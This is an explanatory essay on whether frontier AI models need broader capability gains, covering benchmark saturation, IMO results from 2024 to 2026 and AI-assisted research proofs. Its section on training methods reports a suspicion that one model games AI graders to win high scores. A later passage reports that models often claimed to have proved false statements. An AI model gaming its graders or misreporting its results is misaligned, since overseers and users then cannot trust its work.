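# Whether Frontier AI Models Still Need General Capability Gains After Success on Narrow Benchmarks

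## What the question means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name had scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Later that year, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested a successor to that model and five other models on tasks from daily work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

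The question is whether fixing the shortfall on ordinary work requires models with more general capability, or whether better use and narrower training of current models would be enough. General capability is what a model's performance on many different tasks has in common, as opposed to skill at one kind of task. A model's skill in one field can differ from its general capability. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score per model, and Epoch AI also computes versions of it for single fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167.

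### Needed for what

Whether further capability gains are needed depends on the goal. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's strongest public model is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks, but that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. Five goals, listed from least to most demanding, cover most of the dispute: passing a contest, proving a given open conjecture, choosing a worthwhile problem, finishing an office assignment from messy files, and carrying out AI research unaided.

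In a mathematics contest, someone else has written the problem, a solution exists, a gifted student can find it in an hour or two, and the graders can recognize a correct answer.

An open conjecture may turn out to be unprovable, and any proof may be enormous. But the problem is already fully stated, and a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language) can settle whether a proof is correct. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the most famous case so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude, over about six weeks according to Business Today's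 *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Two bodies from the community around the proof language Lean certified the proof a day later. Alpöge says he steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. This is a major success at proving a given conjecture, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude would have picked the approach alone. It is no evidence that Claude would have picked the problem, which Riemann supplied and the Clay Mathematics Institute had already marked as important with a $1 million prize.

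Choosing a worthwhile problem is a separate goal because no program can check the choice, and other researchers may take years to agree on whether it was good.

A reader may wonder why an office assignment stands above the Riemann hypothesis. The order does not follow how hard people find these things. It follows, roughly, how much of the task nobody has written down and how many different abilities have to work together. Epoch AI, in a review of benchmarks of economic value, describes one called APEX-Agents, for which investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks. The model gets a prompt and a simulated workplace that typically contains many files and applications with no bearing on the job. It has to work out which ones matter, what the reader of the finished document wants, and when the thing is good enough to send. (One could fairly argue for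 swapping this goal with the choice of a problem. Little below depends on it.)

AI research draws on all of these abilities. Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks that such research involves, in six categories, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Epoch AI calls the list, which is based on a literature review and brainstorming, a first attempt. Even so, the list shows that "unaided" is a demanding standard, because a system that could do fifty-five of sixty tasks would speed up a laboratory a great deal but would still need people for the other five.

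### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model very large amounts of text and other data and have it predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch a training algorithm nudges the weights so that the tokens which really came next would have received a higher probability. Prediction across novels, program code and physics notes rewards knowledge of what those texts are about, and so pretraining gives a model much of its breadth. The usual yardstick is perplexity:

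perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models (models after pretraining alone) over time and has proposed it as a way to track progress.

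Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, and an automatic check marks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or running tests on the program. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make whatever the model did in its successful attempts more likely. Because nobody has to write example solutions, developers can repeat this as often as their budget allows.

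They do need the check, but no automatic one exists for a hard-to-verify task such as choosing a research direction, and a second AI model can be a poor substitute. The Remote Labor Index is a test built from paid freelance projects. When its team replaced human judges with AI judges, the AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Developers who train a model against such a judge reward whatever earns a high score from it, whether or not the work is good. In thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz suspects something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems to him very good at pursuing what an AI grader will score highly, though this is one user's impression. Work in mathematics and programming can be checked easily and reliably, which is probably at least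 part of why scores there ran ahead of scores elsewhere.

Two more things affect what a finished model achieves without changing its weights. One is inference compute, the computation the model uses while working on a task, including long reasoning and repeated attempts. The other is the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions and manages its attempts. Their effect can be large. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a model must discover the rules by acting. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% there with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with a specialised one. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting more out of an unchanged model through prompts, a better harness or more inference compute. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability,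 or the testers may not have drawn it out.

### Three questions that writers run together

The Live Science article, which discusses whether GPT-6 Astra has shown general intelligence, also notes that closed puzzles do not capture the open-ended world, that the best score depended on the harness, and that each task cost more than on the previous model. These are all good points, but they belong to different questions, which are commonly mixed together.

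Whether there is a gap between the test and the goal depends as much on how the goal is defined as on how performance is measured. In 2025, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval from the work of professionals in 44 occupations and found that the best models approached industry experts in the quality of their work. A year later, Hong found that no model met an employer's standard. Both findings can be true, since a report may be close to an expert's in quality and still need repairs before anyone can use it. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether a model matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He answers "almost", but adds that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, because computer work is only one of their many tasks.

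If there is a gap, the next question is whether a generally stronger model, narrower training, or better use of the same model would close it. A company whose AI drafts contracts badly could wait for a stronger model, train the present one on contracts, or leave the weights alone and supply better instructions, a search tool and more time. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives two examples of specialization. OpenAI trained the model to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, and a version configured for lawyers did better on a legal benchmark than the general one. These are OpenAI's own results, and "configured" could mean different weights or only different instructions and tools, so the legal example could show either narrower training or better use of the same model.

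The answer depends largely on transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. If practice at mathematics also made a model better at planning a project, developers could keep training on tasks that are easy to check, and the model would improve at other work too. If it did not, each kind of work would need its own training material and grading method. Anthropic, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, claims that Fable 5.2 got substantially better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. The claim does not identify which training produced the gain. To establish transfer, researchers have to give one copy of a model the extra training, withhold it from another, and compare the two on a task the training did not cover.

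The question is partly whether further gains are available at an acceptable cost. A stronger model might be the only remedy and still be out of reach or too expensive. Prices change quickly, and in both directions. Live Science, drawing on the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that GPT-6 Astra cost about 75% more per task than its predecessor. Eleven weeks after that launch, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which by the company's own figures beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional assignments at less than a third of the cost. The acceptable cost also depends on the task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, let alone a later and larger model. For those tasks, a further gain in capability would be worth little unless it also made the work cheaper.

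### What a score can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. The result is usually a single score, the share of tasks the model gets right. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why these scores overstate how useful models really are: designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier models, without comparing models to people; they often choose only tasks that are easy to grade; and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

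There is a further problem that would remain even if none of this were so. A share cannot exceed 100%. A standard formula from the theory of examinations makes the chance of solving a task depend on the difference between ability a and difficulty d:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving the task. If its ability then rises five times by one unit while the tasks stay the same, its score goes to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The first unit adds 23 points and the fifth adds about one. A model that stopped improving after the fourth step would stay at 98%, and its chart would look almost the same as that of a model that kept improving. A flat stretch at the top of a benchmark's curve is therefore poor evidence of whether progress has stopped or continued.

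If one model scores 97% and another scores 99%, the weaker model makes three times as many errors. On the formula above, their abilities differ by about 1.1 units, the same as the gap between scores of 50% and 75%. This difference matters to a user who has to find and repair every mistake, and it matters more in tasks with many steps, where small error rates compound.

The two points may also be luck. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, estimate the uncertainty of the difference between two scores s1 and s2 as

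SE = √( s1(1 − s1)/n + s2(1 − s2)/n )

With n = 100 questions, the standard error for the pair above is 2.0 points. The observed gap is therefore about one standard error, below the 1.96 needed to meet the usual 95% threshold. A gap of that size would meet the threshold only on a test with at least roughly 375 questions. Akhtar and colleagues are stricter, by default replacing n with its square root so that benchmarks with very many questions do not look more precise than they are.

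On this basis, Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. If the best models cluster at a low score, they call it stagnation, which a later advance in training or method may end. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined showed saturation. They sort benchmarks into five bands of saturation, from very low to very high, but the exact bands deserve some caution. When they replaced the square root of n with n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though the ranking held up well. They also note that where a benchmark was a valid test of a task, saturation means that one can regard the task as solved.

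Scores of 97% and 99% don't show how the two models would do on harder tasks, because a model that can barely answer the hardest question scores about the same as one that could answer far harder ones. On a more difficult test the pair might score 20% and 60%, both score zero, or change places, since the last few errors on the easier test may have come from careless slips or a faulty answer key. A test that supplies every problem also doesn't measure how well a model chooses one. Even on the tasks the test does contain, an average can hide how dependable a model is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a benchmark about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average over single attempts cannot be lower than that and is probably a good deal higher, but the 62.5% figure is more useful to an analyst who will ask only once and doesn't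 already know the answer.

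## Competition mathematics, problem by problem

Passing a contest is the least demanding of the five goals, and models have a long public record on it. Most attention has gone to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone with pen and paper. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Epoch AI stresses in its preview of the 2025 contest that contestants must prove their answers. Human experts mark each solution from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42, and a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point.

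Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, so the threshold depends on how well the students did that year. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, report that it was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A medal is therefore a poor measure of an AI model's ability. A model can win gold without any new ability if that year's problems happen to be easy for it and hard for the students.

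The difficulty of the problems solved is a better guide. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems in steps of five on his math olympiad hardness scale (MOHS). A 5 is easy by olympiad standards, though most school students could not solve it. A 30 is medium-hard, a 40 is hard, and a 50 is "brutal". The ratings are one respected coach's judgement of how hard people find the problems.

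Models can differ considerably in which problems are hard for them. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems on the IMO: AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only geometry. Together they solved four problems for 28 points, one point short of gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that experts had to translate the problems for the two systems, which then ran for two to three days. AlphaProof's best result was on a problem rated 40, which almost no student solved. But it relied on a long and tedious case-by-case analysis, and it failed on a problem rated 35 that could not be solved that way.

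### Five problems out of six

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. DeepMind's model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, read the official problem statements and wrote ordinary prose proofs within the students' time limit. The ratings and descriptions below come from Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

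| Problem | Field | MOHS | What it takes a person | What the two models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight | Proved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Long, dull work | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Trying the obvious thing | Took the same route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | A fair number of cases | Took the same route as people |
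| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Trying the obvious thing | Took the same route as people |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Did not find the right answer |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five problems were rated 25 or lower on Chen's scale, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other paper since 2000 had five problems rated that low, and only two earlier problems in that period were rated 50. Because no 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50, a model that could solve problems rated up to 30 and a model that could solve problems rated up to 45 would both have scored 35 points.

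Epoch AI then asks whether models had already solved problems as hard as these five, and gives three comparisons. In May 2025, Google had announced that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the same format. AlphaProof had solved the problem rated 40 the year before. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that runs models on newly released contests, had tested publicly available models on the 2025 IMO. With four tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on both problems rated 15.

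For each of its four tries in the MathArena comparison, a model made 32 attempts and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro still averaged only 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, says that none of the public models in that trial produced a completely correct solution, which conflicts with Epoch AI's account. On either account, the public models came close to some proofs but could not reliably finish them.

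Epoch AI concludes that the experimental models' improvement was in reliability. They had one submission per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Getting all five right requires high reliability on each problem. A model that is right 80% of the time on each problem, with independent errors, will get all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95% per problem, the figure is 77%.

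Reliability of this kind is also interesting because no program can directly check a proof written in prose, yet mathematicians agree closely on which proofs are valid. If a model can learn that standard, it might learn others that experts recognize but cannot write down as a test. Proofs are only fairly hard to verify, however, since two graders will settle most disputes by finding the faulty step.

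### Problem 1

The easiest problem on the paper best illustrates how differently people and models can reach the same answer. It concerns all the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, where n is at least 3. These points form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is called sunny if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to cover all the points with n different lines and find every possible number of sunny lines among them.

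A person can solve the problem mainly by counting the points on the triangle's boundary, of which there are 3n − 3. A line that does not run along a side meets the boundary in at most two places, so n such lines cover at most 2n boundary points. When n is 4 or more, 2n is smaller than 3n − 3, so at least one of the lines must run along a side, and that line is not sunny. Removing it leaves the same problem with a triangle one size smaller, one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, where there are only six points and a short check shows that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

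Chen's solution carries out the reduction in one sentence, because a reader can see that taking a side off the triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. Both experimental models proved this step correctly but needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI guesses that the models lack anything like human spatial intuition and needed more thinking time to work around this. No public model in MathArena's trial solved the problem, although Chen gives it the lowest difficulty rating on the exam.

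A human difficulty scale put Problem 1 twenty points below Problem 3, yet models had more trouble with Problem 1. This weakens Epoch AI's own argument, because it means that a model's having once solved a problem rated 30 is only rough evidence that it could solve five problems rated 25 or lower. The stronger part of Epoch AI's case comes from reading the proofs. In Problem 3, for example, both models substituted well-chosen numbers into the given condition and worked out the consequences, much as Chen does.

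The result was also more surprising than "we didn't learn much" suggests. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6. Two models solved five, including Problem 3. The third problem is usually much harder than this one was, but proving five out of six was still a large improvement on what language models could do a few months earlier.

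*MathArena* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 91.7% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants. No model reached 25% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where contestants write proofs. The two contests draw on similar school mathematics, and strong students take the AIME to qualify for the USAMO. Even within contest mathematics, then, models had become excellent at finding answers without becoming good at proving them, probably because developers can check a number automatically and train on the result.

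The MathArena team used the 2025 papers because it found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, meaning that test problems or their solutions had appeared in the training data. Testing a model on a contest held after its release removes that risk, but the model still has an advantage from the breadth of its training data. One 2025 USAMO problem was related to Gabriel graphs, a specialist topic, and Epoch AI notes that models spotted the connection, which the organisers probably expected no student to make. This knowledge did not help the models enough to solve the problem.

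### General methods or contest training

The strength of the 2025 result as evidence of general capability depends on how the companies achieved it. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, a later account of its work on research problems, describes the 2025 system as a "general-purpose reasoning model". Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote at the time that the gains came from general advances in reinforcement learning and inference compute, not from a narrow method built for the task. If he is right, the gains might transfer to other long, hard-to-check work, whereas a gold medal won by drilling the system on olympiad proofs would be evidence only of skill at those proofs.

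DeepMind made a more modest claim. Luong and Lockhart say the company trained its model with new reinforcement learning techniques that can use more data on problem-solving and theorem-proving. It also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. This is far less preparation than a student does, but it was still specific to the IMO.

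Marcus and Davis were impressed by the scores but not persuaded by the claim of generality. Neither company had explained why its system worked so much better than earlier ones, so they saw little reason to assume that the unknown techniques would work on other kinds of problems. OpenAI's proofs were also written in an odd, clipped style, full of self-reassurances, that no ordinary language model used, which suggested to them that the system was not simply a standard model. This is weak evidence, since heavy reinforcement learning might produce the same style in a general model. Another possible explanation for the scores required no new training. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that a multi-step procedure got the public Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems, though with hints on two of them.

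Later releases resolve part of the question. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena's newer tests, reports that by May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USAMO. A panel of AI models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. GPT-5.5 is a general commercial model, and the best models had scored below 25% on the contest a year before. Google DeepMind (2026) also reported that the January 2026 version of Deep Think clearly beat the version that had won gold, scoring about 90% on a set of olympiad-level problems under human grading.

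Olympiad proofs no longer require a separate system that does little else. But a general-purpose model may still owe this ability to very large amounts of proof training, which companies seldom describe. An exception is NVIDIA, whose researchers entered the 2026 IMO and published their method. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained two specialist versions of a general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One learned from 414,890 worked examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs. The other practised by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless for the original model. The system that resulted from this narrow training won gold. Both general products and contest specialists have now reached this level, so the medals alone don't show how much of the ability came from general capability and how much from training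 on proofs.

A gold medal also did not imply creativity. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, examined the public version of the winning model and found it better than earlier models at using background knowledge and at precise computation, but limited in creativity. The public version failed all six attempts at the problem rated 35 that AlphaProof had not solved. The version that won gold was different and may have done better.

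### Who ran the test

Mathematicians objected less to the proofs than to the comparison with students. Riehl points out that models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Students would probably also score higher if several of them could work separately and hand in only their best paper. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a correct proof, since they can use a model the same way, but it does matter to someone who takes the medal as a comparison between a model's single attempt and a single student's.

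Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won IMO gold as a boy, declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance, Marcus and Davis report. He listed ways to improve a team's apparent performance, including withdrawing silently when it had no satisfactory solution. Similarly, if ten companies try a contest and only the successful ones announce their results, the public record will show only successes. Epoch AI had allowed for this in its forecast, noting that Google might publish AlphaProof's 2025 results only if they were impressive.

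DeepMind and OpenAI had their 2025 gold-medal solutions graded differently. DeepMind had agreed to take part beforehand, and IMO coordinators graded its solutions by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI ran its own test and hired former IMO medallists as graders. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that Thang Luong of DeepMind objected to OpenAI's claim for this reason. However, OpenAI published its proofs, which let anyone competent check them for errors, and Marcus and Davis accepted all five as correct. Official grading also has limits. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that his organization could not validate the companies' methods, how much compute they used, or whether a person had helped.

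Doubts about what would come next have proved less accurate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. Marcus and Davis dismissed a forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year as "pure fantasy". Models have since contributed to the proofs of famous conjectures. Buzzard was still right that a contest result did not show that models could help research mathematicians, although they were able to soon afterward.

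### Full marks in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, seven of 666 students earned a perfect score of 42. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) said their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0 respectively, had done the same. Richard Chen, in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), credited RedNote with being first.

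The evidence for the claimed perfect scores varies considerably. Xiaohongshu said it received the problems only after the students had finished, no person intervened, and it sent its solutions to the organisers for grading. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian report, says the organisers graded both companies' entries. These details come from the companies, so for now the two scores rest largely on their word, although the organisers could easily contradict it.

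Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported four more perfect scores of 42. He declared that AI had "moved well past IMO math". Agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, according to Jurnalul, an important detail that many other reports left out.

NVIDIA's official entry gives some idea of how reliable AI graders are. The official human graders gave it 30 points out of 42, with full marks on every problem except 3 and 6, which earned one point each. The team's own AI verifier estimated roughly 32 at the end of the contest, as did a separate panel of AI judges afterwards. The two-point error is small, but all of it fell on Problems 3 and 6, where the AI graders gave about twice the credit that the human graders did. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share,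 so adding more AI judges would not necessarily help. AI grading is least reliable on the hardest problems, which determine whether an entry earns full marks or a score in the thirties.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter test. Its researchers ran five models on the 2026 problems, which were released after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have trained on them. A proof earned seven points if it was complete and zero if any essential step was missing. A different AI model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 earned full marks both in Anthropic's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, the harness the team was promoting. Among these reports, this is the best evidence of a perfect score by a general model, partly because the team had nothing to gain from a result in Anthropic's agent that AutoFyn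 could not improve on.

AutoFyn did help the other models. It raised the average score of GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, from 20.7 points to 32.0 with no change to the model. But none of the 18 runs of models below the frontier solved Problem 3, whichever harness they used. Similarly, when NVIDIA's team let its system keep searching after the deadline, it produced a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven, but made no progress on Problem 3. Better use of these models gained them many points, but only a stronger model solved Problem 3. A different harness might yet let weaker models solve it too, since *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that both GPT-5.6 Sol and the openly available Kimi K3 solved formal versions of all six problems with an elaborate harness.

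NVIDIA's gold also shows the limits of comparing systems by medal. The gold threshold in 2026 was 29 points. Four complete solutions are worth 28, so the system needed the single points it earned on Problems 3 and 6. DeepMind's systems also solved four problems in 2024, when the threshold was again 29, and took silver. The two results differ by two points for unfinished proofs. A larger difference, which the medals do not record, is that NVIDIA's system worked in ordinary language and found its four complete proofs within 76 minutes of search on each day's problems.

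### From contests to other work

Several models score at or near 42 on the IMO, so it can no longer separate the best of them. The same happened with MathArena's original contests within a year, and its team moved on to harder material. The team also warns that contests with so few proof problems can track the field's progress but cannot reliably rank models. With only six problems, one unlucky topic can change the order.

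The scores establish that the best current models can usually write a complete and correct proof for a clearly stated problem that a strong student could solve in a few hours, including new problems they cannot have memorized. An employer whose work consisted of such problems would not need to wait for a more capable model.

Olympiad problems are tidier than most paid work, and they never ask for a proof of something false. A contestant can therefore spend all four and a half hours looking for a proof, while a mathematician with a new conjecture first has to find out whether it is worth trying to prove. When MathArena's team gave models altered claims from recent research papers, the models often claimed to have proved false statements.

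## Research mathematics after the contests

If models had become good only at contests, they should have had less success as they moved toward research, where nobody can guarantee that a problem has a manageable proof.

### Solved problems and open ones

FrontierMath lies partway between contests and research. Epoch AI commissioned its problems from mathematicians and keeps almost all of them unpublished, so that the solutions stay out of training data. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number or a formula, which a program can check. A model gets full credit for the right answer even without a proof. Tier 4, the hardest level, contains problems intended to resemble small research projects. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, or two or three problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

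The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems. The corrections can explain very little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers on file, and the best model of July 2025 did as well on those problems as on the rest but got no credit for them, its true score would have been only about 9% (5% ÷ 0.58).

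Epoch AI also tests models on 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) in the official run and reportedly five across all attempts.

GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the research-level problems in Tier 4 and 3% on the open Erdős problems. Whoever wrote a Tier 4 problem already knew the answer, whereas people, and lately models, have tried and failed to solve these Erdős problems. Under the formula given earlier for the chance of solving a task, a model succeeds 97.6% of the time when its ability exceeds the difficulty by 3.7 units, and 3% of the time when it falls 3.5 units short. The same ability would therefore produce both scores if the Erdős problems were about seven units harder. Tier 4 could not have revealed this gap, because GPT-6 Astra is already close to the maximum score.

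The most famous proofs of 2026 took weeks or millions of dollars, far more than a benchmark can usually spend on each of 68 problems. The low score therefore doesn't rule out GPT-6 Astra solving the other 63, but it does show that even in mathematics, its strongest field, there is plenty of room for a better model or a much larger effort with the same one.

### Navier–Stokes and the October release

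Models had begun to settle well-known open problems a few months before GPT-6 Astra's launch. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Independent mathematicians verified the argument, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. In November a PNAS study found that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts. This is rare evidence of what a model can do without a mathematician's guidance, but it is weaker if GPT-5.5 Pro could have seen the published solution.

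The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay institute's seven Millennium Prize problems is, roughly, to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. Alpöge had been working on it for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts that on 31 August he posted a cryptic message, which people at OpenAI took to mean Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. The next day OpenAI set a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing to work on a group of problems. About a week later it announced a solution.

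Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that OpenAI's agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows a smooth force in a proof of breakdown. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out the full result in Lean, and that Buckmaster had posted related results hours earlier, building on a program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

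On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research output and warns that some may contain problems. Many came with Lean proofs. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) reports that he downloaded all the proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but understood none of them. His check shows that each Lean proof proves some formal statement, but not that the statement means what the manuscript claims.

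A later OpenAI result on matrix multiplication needs more checking than the presence of a Lean file would suggest. The textbook way to multiply two n × n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about n³ steps, and since the late 1960s researchers have looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. The October release included methods that get arbitrarily close to an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November OpenAI claimed a proof that no method can do better. Mediafax points out that the accompanying Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, while the manuscript makes the broader claim. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* adds that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the true exponent is 2.

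The day before, OpenAI and Anthropic had published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be computed efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, but that there was no public record of a thorough review by mathematicians.

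### The Riemann proof and its checks

The zeta function, ζ(s), starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a version in terms of primes. The number of primes up to n should differ by no more than about √n from what one would expect if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. For n equal to one trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the difference should be no more than about one million.

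By October, AI had already proved that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line. Aaronson says this result has most of the consequences that number theorists wanted from the full hypothesis.

Alpöge's approach derives from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting analogous to the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations and credits Claude with proposing the chain's length, about √X steps for a sum over primes up to X.

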